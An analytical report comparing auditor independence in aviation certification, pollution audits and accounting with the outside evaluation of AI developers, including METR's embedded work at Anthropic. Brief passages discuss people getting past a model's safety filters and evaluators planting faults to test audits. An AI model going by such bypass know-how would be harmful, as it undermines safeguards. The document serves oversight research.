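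Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA about several problems they knew of. Early in the programme, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of this, but none told the FAA. In 2016, another representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues reviewed the concern, decided that it did not affect any requirement, and made minor adjustments. The FAA did not hear about that either.

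These employees had the access and skill to find serious problems, and they did find them. In the formula for audit quality, *d* was high, but *r*, the probability that a finding reached the people relying on the check, was low. The committee attributes this partly to fear, but also to two other causes: representatives had no duty to report such concerns, and colleagues sometimes persuaded them that the concerns did not matter.

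The ODA programme also changed how concerns could reach the government. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed the members of its unit, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This spared the agency many routine questions but gave Boeing more control over what the agency heard. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems said that FAA appointees under the older system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, although the FAA rarely removed anyone in practice.

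### What Boeing's employees said about pressure

The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among members of its unit in November 2016. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Employees blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for Boeing and the FAA at once.

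If 520 people answered, about 200 reported pressure. The unit had some 1,500 members, so roughly two thirds did not take part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The answers do not show how often anyone gave in. But even if nobody else in the unit felt pressure, those 200 people would be more than one in eight members.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed another result, that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure. He told the committee that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. But knowing how to report pressure does not help employees much if they expect to suffer for doing so.

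Delegation explains only part of the disaster. The FAA's own managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in ways that favoured Boeing, including on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX. When the agency later surveyed its safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the wider safety organisation replied. Boeing did not pay these government employees, but it could still influence them through their superiors.

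In January 2020, an official committee that the transport secretary set up after the crashes found the certification system effective and recommended improving it instead of ending delegation. This more favourable view is compatible with much of the House committee's evidence. The FAA delegated a new and dangerous function that it should have kept under its own policy, so the case against delegating familiar, low-risk work is much weaker.

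### What has changed since the crashes

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which strengthened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the agency had sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on these employees.

The Act also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety practices, which it did through more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had reorganised its unit to separate members from the managers whose work they checked. The panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but found that some remained, particularly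 in decisions about salary and about whom to furlough first.

Some engineers told the panel that they had hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors who influenced the engineers' pay and careers also took part in the yearly audit of the engineers' work for the FAA. When the panel asked for measurements that would show whether Boeing's reforms were working, Boeing did not provide any. Five years after the second crash, an employee could still be penalized at work for making an unwelcome decision on the government's behalf.

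The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). On 30 March 2026 it also replaced its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013) with a stricter order. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* reports that the new order forbids companies to interfere with unit members, explicitly allows members to speak to the FAA, and provides for the agency to approve them. Members must also take ethics training every year, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Rolls Out Mandatory Ethics Training for Aviation Teams* (2026).

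These changes address some of the weaknesses that the MAX exposed. An engineer whose manager dismisses a concern can now take it straight to the regulator. But Boeing still pays the engineer, and a ban on retaliation is hard to enforce when the retaliation is a slightly smaller raise or a duller assignment.

The FAA has continued to delegate tasks to Boeing. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) reported that the agency had renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, after finding improvements in most of the areas it was monitoring. In 2022, Boeing had asked for five years and received three, according to Air Freight News.

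The FAA was more cautious about airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some of these planes. In July 2026, the FAA announced that findings about production quality had been comparable whoever issued the certificates, and it let Boeing resume issuing all of them (FAA, 2026).

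The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and the result is good evidence that a manufacturer's employees can do this job properly under close supervision. But everyone at Boeing knew that the regulator was comparing the results, and the test covered only production. An aircraft can match its approved design and still crash because the design is dangerous, as happened with MCAS. The test therefore has little bearing on whether Boeing's employees would report a flaw in a new design that their managers wanted to approve.

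### The same scale for catastrophic AI risk

AI developers make safety claims about harms that would rank at the top of any of these scales. A biological attack of the kind Anthropic considers in its risk report could kill very many people. Under IEC 61508's table of consequences, an independent organisation would have to assess the protection against it. Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low" would not change this, because the table is based on the size of the harm. Where the standard leaves a choice, the novelty and complexity of AI systems would also favour the more independent option. IEEE 1012's strictest arrangement would also separate the assessors from the developer's management and budget.

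ISO 26262 would be more lenient, since it lets a separate department assess even the most serious hazards in a car. But its scale was made for cars, and because a steering fault in one car can kill only a limited number of people, the scale has no level for an event that kills thousands.

IEC 61508 also allows, within limits, for an in-house body with separate management and resources. A large conglomerate might have one. Creating one would be much harder for a company that mainly develops AI models, where the same executives run nearly everything and most employees' shares depend on the same product. Even if a body met the definition, its assessment would still be first-party.

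A less serious claim needs less independence from its assessor. If a developer claims that its customer service model rarely quotes the wrong price, an engineer from another team could reasonably check it, and the scale gives no reason to pay for more independence. A developer that wanted to use outside assessors sparingly could therefore reserve them for its most serious claims, but it should not decide alone which claims those are. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an old system shows how a company can play down a hazard before anyone independent looks at it. ISO 26262's strict review of the hazard analysis would be a good rule to copy.

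The comparison with AI is weakest where the engineering standards rely on numbers. For a safety system that operates continuously, SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Nobody can demonstrate this by testing alone, because 95 percent confidence would require about 300 million hours, or some 34,000 years, without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, and for software they follow development methods that the standard prescribes for each level.

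A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and developers have not agreed on methods that would justify confidence in a model at a given level. Unlike a valve, a model also faces people who search for ways to make it fail, so a failure rate measured last month may mean little once someone finds a new way past the safeguards.

An outside organisation therefore could not certify an AI model the way it certifies a shutdown valve. It could examine the evidence, test the safeguards and judge the developer's argument, but two competent assessors might disagree about the result. An AI audit should be expected to establish less, but the developer's employees still should not do it, because independence matters most when the criteria are vague.

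The lack of standards also makes it hard to copy the FAA's system. Before a regulator can safely delegate, it has to know which parts of the work are routine. The FAA had decades of experience with airliners and detailed requirements, and it still delegated documents on the system that most needed its attention. A regulator of AI would have to decide what to delegate with much less experience, and for models that change every few months.

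## What experiments show about auditors paid by those they audit

The independence rules in accounting and engineering assume that people tend to be too lenient when they judge whoever pays them. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly on outside experts with a paying client. The effect is hard to measure because a clean report can result from either a lenient auditor or a well-run client. Researchers need either a second, more trustworthy measurement of the same thing, or a way to give experts identical evidence and vary only whom they work for.

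### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. They published the results in 2013 in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required a yearly audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. In the group the researchers studied, each factory hired a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the regulator.

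The system already had safeguards like those in accounting. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could decertify any that filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

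The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers left 240 in the old system and put 233, chosen at random, in a reformed one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
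- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system, for research only. Auditors in the old system had reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit for airborne dust, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of factories just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it, while 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

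The table below combines all the pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the researchers' estimates, on the assumption that auditors never reported a breach where there was none.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings actually within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
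| Share of breaches that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Share of passing reports that were correct | 66% | 92% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. (The shares of breaches reported, 35 and 86 percent, correspond to the product *dr* and not to the reporting probability *r* alone, because an auditor who never took a sample had no breach to report.)

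The same audit firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked in both systems at once, with the same skills and equipment. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the reformed system. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest firms being keener to join that system.

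Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system. The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator rarely used its harshest measures against slightly dirty factories, so their owners had little to fear even from an honest report. It took such measures, which included cutting off a factory's electricity, in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

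### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat readings or accuracy bonuses, or whether central payment alone would have been enough.

The bonuses began only in the second year, and the timing gives some evidence that they made auditors more truthful. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling during the first year, probably because the factories were cleaning up. When the bonuses started, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, though something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat readings also improved accuracy on their own. Auditors in the old system became more accurate after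 the colleges had rechecked one of their factories, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If higher pay had been the only change, auditors could have pocketed the money or passed some of it back to the factory. With repeat readings alone, factories could still have shopped for a lenient auditor, and auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

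For AI, this is a reason for caution about pooled funding, which on its own would copy just one of the four changes.

The size of the effect may also be specific to Gujarat. Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed before the experiment that the old audits were unreliable, so there was much room for improvement. Roughly three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, although correcting for this made little difference to the main results. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors too. Still, the researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

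### Bias without dishonesty

Most professionals would refuse to cheat knowingly, for example by writing down a reading they never took. But several experiments suggest that their integrity does not completely protect them from their client's influence, even though many believe it does.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five cases to which the accounting rules provided no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 percent.

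The auditors' answers differed even though the client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". More experienced auditors gave similar answers to less experienced ones. But the effect was modest, and the difference in a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

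A second experiment tested whether people who take a side can still judge impartially when they want to. In groups of four, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million.

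The agents now had a reason to be objective and nothing to gain from helping their clients. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment with the same set-up, 57 percent of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25 percent of the agents' estimates were.

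The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly whether they were paid a fixed fee, a share of their client's gains, or the chance of future business. In the third experiment, where all received a fixed fee, it also made no significant difference whether they had chatted with their client beforehand or never met. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with an obvious preference influenced the agents more than money did. That may be right, but each experiment had only 56 agents divided among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or acquaintance. Also, unlike an auditor, an agent in a negotiation is supposed to take a side.

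If the conclusion is right, a flat fee will not make an auditor objective while the auditor still has a client to please. The Gujarat reform went further than a flat fee, because the factory could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor.

Lawyers face a similar problem with expert witnesses. Experts for opposing sides often disagree, but this could be because each lawyer looks for an expert who already holds a convenient view. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out that explanation by assigning experts to sides themselves. They recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They then paid 108 experts to assess the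 same four sex offenders from their case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

The prosecution's experts tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than the defense's experts did. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, which means that if one score were drawn at random from each side, the prosecution's would be higher about 73 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the bias was much greater on the more subjective of the two instruments.

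If the same is true of AI evaluators, their loyalties should affect a judgment that the remaining risk is "very low" much more than a count of harmful requests that got past a filter. Clearer criteria would then help even if developers still paid the evaluators.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the underlying process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often do not notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. Disclosure, like penalties, does little to reduce this kind of bias, because experts who feel objective will sincerely report that they are.

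### When real clients pay

Experiments with imaginary clients can identify a cause, but not how large its effect is in a real market. Researchers have mostly had to estimate that from historical changes and company records.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid to see the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's switch.

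While investors were still paying S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change in S&P's methods or in the economy would not easily explain that pattern, and the comparison with Moody's controls for anything that affected both agencies equally.

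Even so, this was one company's switch, and it was not randomly assigned. Jiang and colleagues also show only that the ratings became more generous, not that they became less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying.

The users of a report can have preferences too. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who produced ratings for a paying investor leaned towards the rating that suited the investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might scrutinise the rating. Having someone other than the audited company pay therefore does not guarantee neutrality. An AI evaluator funded by a rival developer, or by a campaign group with a settled view of the risks, might also be biased, perhaps against the developer.

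Factory inspections provide a much larger set of records. Many clothing, toy and electronics brands require their suppliers to meet standards on things like child labour, working hours and fire safety, and use private auditors to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of people, some trapped behind locked exits.

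Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, adjusting for factors such as the audit team's size and the number of previous audits.

Audit teams reported 8 percent fewer violations, about 5.9 instead of 6.5, when the supplier or its agent paid rather than the brand buying the goods. The buyers usually decided who would pay, and the auditing company's managers said that this did not depend on a factory's record. Teams also reported 4 percent fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before. The company chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send returning auditors to factories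 that had improved.

But unlike in Gujarat, nobody repeated the inspections, so the number of real violations is unknown. Short and colleagues cannot tell whether a returning auditor has grown fond of the managers, has taken a bribe, or is just looking in the same places as last time. The first two are failures of independence, but the third is an honest oversight that a new auditor could correct.

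Teams with better-trained members also reported more violations, about 0.14 more for each additional training course that the best-trained member had taken. Four or five additional courses would make up for the difference between a supplier-paid audit and a buyer-paid one. This fits the arithmetic of audit quality, in which skill can make up for a small loss of independence but not a large one.

Payment had a far smaller effect here than the reform had in Gujarat, probably because the suppliers had much less power. Even when a supplier paid, a large buyer had usually ordered the audit and wanted to know the result. In Gujarat, the factory picked the auditor, and the regulator only skimmed the reports because it did not believe them. How much payment distorts an audit seems to depend heavily on what else the payer controls and whether anyone else reads the results closely.

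### Why some studies find no effect of fees

The main evidence on the other side comes from research on company accounts. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the consulting fees a company paid its auditor and whether the auditor issued a going concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. They found no significant link with audit fees or total fees either, and the results held up under several other methods of analysis. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many people had feared that auditors would go easy on clients who also bought consulting from them.

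Fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation may outweigh what an auditor could gain by giving in to a client. Suppose keeping quiet would save a client worth $1 million in future profit, but the client has a 20 percent chance of collapsing, and a collapse without a warning would cost the auditor $10 million in damages and lost business. Silence would then cost the auditor $2 million on average, so an auditor who cares only about money would issue the warning. This argument is consistent with the finding in *Does Size Matter?* that auditors were stricter with larger clients.

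*Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies*, a later study of 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, also found no significant relationship between fees and warnings. Studying only bankrupt companies is useful because a warning would have been justified for most of them. In Australia, however, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher consulting fees gave fewer warnings to distressed clients. Bias is not the only possible explanation, because accountants have long argued that consulting teaches them about a client's business. If so, some of the warnings they did not give may have been false alarms.

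*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that warnings are too crude a measure, which is one reason not to read too much into the American results. An auditor can issue every warning that is due and still accept generous estimates elsewhere in the accounts.

A company can also change its auditor. In 2019 the American Accounting Association publicised a study of many distressed US companies, most of which had shopped around for a favourable opinion. Those that did became less likely to receive a warning, while misstatements in their accounts became more common. If a company replaces an auditor who was about to warn investors with one who will not, the new auditor's fee may be ordinary. A researcher who compares fees with warnings would then find no connection, even though the company's choice of auditor had changed the outcome.

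DeFond's explanation is still plausible, and it identifies conditions under which a paid auditor can be trusted. A company's collapse is public and usually comes soon after a missed warning. Investors know who signed the opinion, and they can sue. Pollution from a factory in Gujarat rarely exposed an individual auditor this way. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence there that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but the reward was evidently too small to keep most reports honest.

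Many AI safety claims are more like the pollution readings. If a developer wrongly calls the risk of a biological attack "very low", there may still be no attack for years, and the evaluator who agreed would face no consequences. If an attack did happen, the damage to the evaluator's reputation would come too late to prevent it.

### From paid outsiders to employees

These studies are good evidence that experts can favour a client without being dishonest, and that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can change what they report. They are much weaker evidence about a company's own staff, because the auditors in Gujarat, the forensic experts, the rating agencies and the factory inspectors all worked for outside organisations or for themselves.

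The argument that employees are at least as biased is therefore partly an inference. The influences in these studies are mostly weaker versions of those on an employee. The accountants who favoured a company had only read that it had hired them, whereas an employee works there. An inspector who returns to a factory once a year knows its managers slightly, while an employee may eat lunch with the people they audit. An employee also depends on the company for their entire income. If the weaker influences cause bias, the stronger ones probably do too.

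But a stronger tie does not always produce more bias. Agents who had got to know their clients were not significantly more biased than those who had only exchanged paperwork with them. Employees could also be more candid than paid outsiders. They do not have to be agreeable to win the next contract, and a company that wants to find its own faults can promote the people who find them. Employees may also have to live with the consequences of a fault they missed.

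Few experiments directly compare internal and external auditors. *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* describes one that its authors believe was the first to include both. The participants advised either the buyer or the seller in the sale of a company and judged how likely it was that some of its inventory was obsolete. Obsolete inventory lowers the price, which favors the buyer. The external auditors gave similar judgments whichever side they advised, but the internal auditors thought obsolescence was more likely when they were advising the buyer.

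This supports the inference, with some reservations. The auditors were acting as consultants, and the internal auditors might have been more careful if they had been giving assurance. The external auditors' objectivity also conflicts with the experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which similar professionals leaned towards the company that had supposedly hired them. One experiment cannot settle how the two groups compare.

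Other evidence suggests that an employee's position within the company affects how accurate their assessments are. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on two teams at the same credit rating agency that assessed the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

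Professional loyalty may also help internal auditors stay objective. Burt, who ran two experiments on their status as insiders, treats that status as both an advantage and a possible threat to their objectivity. He proposes reminding them that they belong to a profession, and cites a 1989 study in which members of the Institute of Internal Auditors resisted such threats when they had their membership in mind. Safety researchers at AI companies have no equivalent body with a long-established code, though many feel a strong loyalty to the field.

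Research findings on internal auditors are also hard to combine. 湯下 (2026) reviewed experiments on their independence and objectivity in *内部監査人の独立性・客観性に関する実験研究と測定尺度の再検討*, and found that researchers measure these qualities in many ways, depending on the purpose of the study. A result about how internal auditors assess a risk may not apply to whether they would report a colleague's mistake. Reviews of these experiments are scarce, so there is no agreed estimate of how biased employees are.

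On this evidence, an employee's judgment probably leans towards the employer, most of all where the criteria are vague. Nobody has measured the size of that bias well, so it would be wrong to apply the 8 percent from the factory audits or the 80 percent from Gujarat to an AI developer's staff.

### How to test this on AI evaluators

None of these studies involved AI evaluators, but researchers could adapt the designs. The repeat reading is the simplest to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests behind a developer's safety claim, without telling the first team which ones. It could then compare the results of evaluators the developer chose with those of evaluators assigned at random. This would work for capability tests and for attempts to get past a filter, where a second team can measure the result itself. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model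 available, because models change quickly.

Overall judgments of risk have no second reading to compare them with. Researchers could instead follow Murrie and colleagues and give many evaluators the same file on a model. Some would believe they were working for the developer, and others for a regulator. A third group could be the developer's own staff, a comparison that most of the existing research lacks. Staff would already know some of the systems, so the file would have to describe another company's model or a fictional one.

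Neither design would show whether the evaluators were right. To test that, researchers could plant a fault, such as a route to the model that its filter does not cover, and record which evaluators find it and which include it in the final report. They could then estimate *d* and *r* separately.

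## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator belongs to another organisation but has nearly the same access as an employee. Ideally, the evaluator is as likely as an insider to find a fault and as likely as an outsider to report it. How close an arrangement comes to this depends on who employs the evaluators, who pays them, who grants their access, who can redact their reports and who can end the arrangement.

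According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees directly. This access lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they may notice things it has overlooked. For instance, someone who had talked to the staff behind Anthropic's contractor platforms might have learned that the bioweapons filter did not run there.

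### METR's income and what AI companies give it

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, relies mainly on donations. The donors it lists include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, pooled philanthropic funds, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its funding rules are therefore stricter than those of the accounting profession, which lets auditors take payment from the companies they audit.

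METR does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Developers measure and charge for the use of their models in tokens, which are small chunks of text, so free tokens amount to free computing. METR uses them for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for that work or do less of it.

Accounting's limits on fees suggest a way to judge how much this matters. Suppose that one developer's tokens would have cost METR $3 million, and that METR raises $15 million a year. The gift would equal 20 percent of METR's income, above the 15 percent at which the accounting code starts to restrict dependence on a listed client. If the tokens were worth $150,000, the gift would equal only 1 percent, and few people would worry about it. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

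### From approval to redaction

METR's publishing terms have improved since 2025. In August 2025, METR could publish its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 model only with OpenAI's approval. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, later listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to trust METR on that point, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

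Anthropic likewise had the power to veto a review that METR published on 20 October 2026. A veto matters even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator drafts with it in mind. Readers also cannot tell how many reports a developer has blocked.

By then Anthropic had already announced better terms for the future. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it said that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information.

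Anthropic had a wider right to redact the assessment of its research that METR published on 5 November, and could remove any non-public information. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

A veto lowers *r* in the audit formula, because the evaluator may find a fault and be unable to report it. A redaction right need not lower *r* if the conclusion survives, but it keeps readers from checking that conclusion, so they have to rely more on the evaluator's competence and honesty. METR's right to disclose the redactions helps, since readers at least know when they are relying on METR alone.

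### What METR found at Anthropic

The 5 November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

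METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the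 benchmarks.

A reader with only this evidence could believe almost anything between a slight acceleration and a near tripling. METR had much more evidence, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

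In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read METR as implying that the redacted case was stronger than the public one. He especially regretted losing METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop AI from speeding up research further. He still thought the redactions were worth accepting if the alternative was no report, and he suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

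Investors do not see an accountant's working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors can read them and decide whether the evidence supported the accountant's opinion. No equivalent inspector can review METR's evidence. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

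### Evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic

METR did not avoid embarrassing Anthropic, as an evaluator that depended too heavily on the company presumably would have. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

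METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was not false, and an outsider could hardly have faulted it. METR needed inside access to see how much uncertainty Anthropic had left out, and some freedom to publish to report it.

METR also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's people evidently could work inside the company and still disagree with it in public.

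A report of rapid progress is not clearly against Anthropic's interest. Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down, and White's letter cites METR's findings as serious before turning to that call. Rapid progress may also impress investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR's headline estimate is therefore weaker evidence of independence than its complaint about the wording or its view of the threshold, neither of which obviously helped Anthropic.

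METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its earlier review of the February risk report, finding that the company's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Two public disagreements in one year make it hard to argue that METR's approval is automatic, though they do not show what METR would do if it found something that could stop a release.

### Accenture and its billion-dollar partnership

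Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, is in a very different position. The two companies announced the arrangement on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

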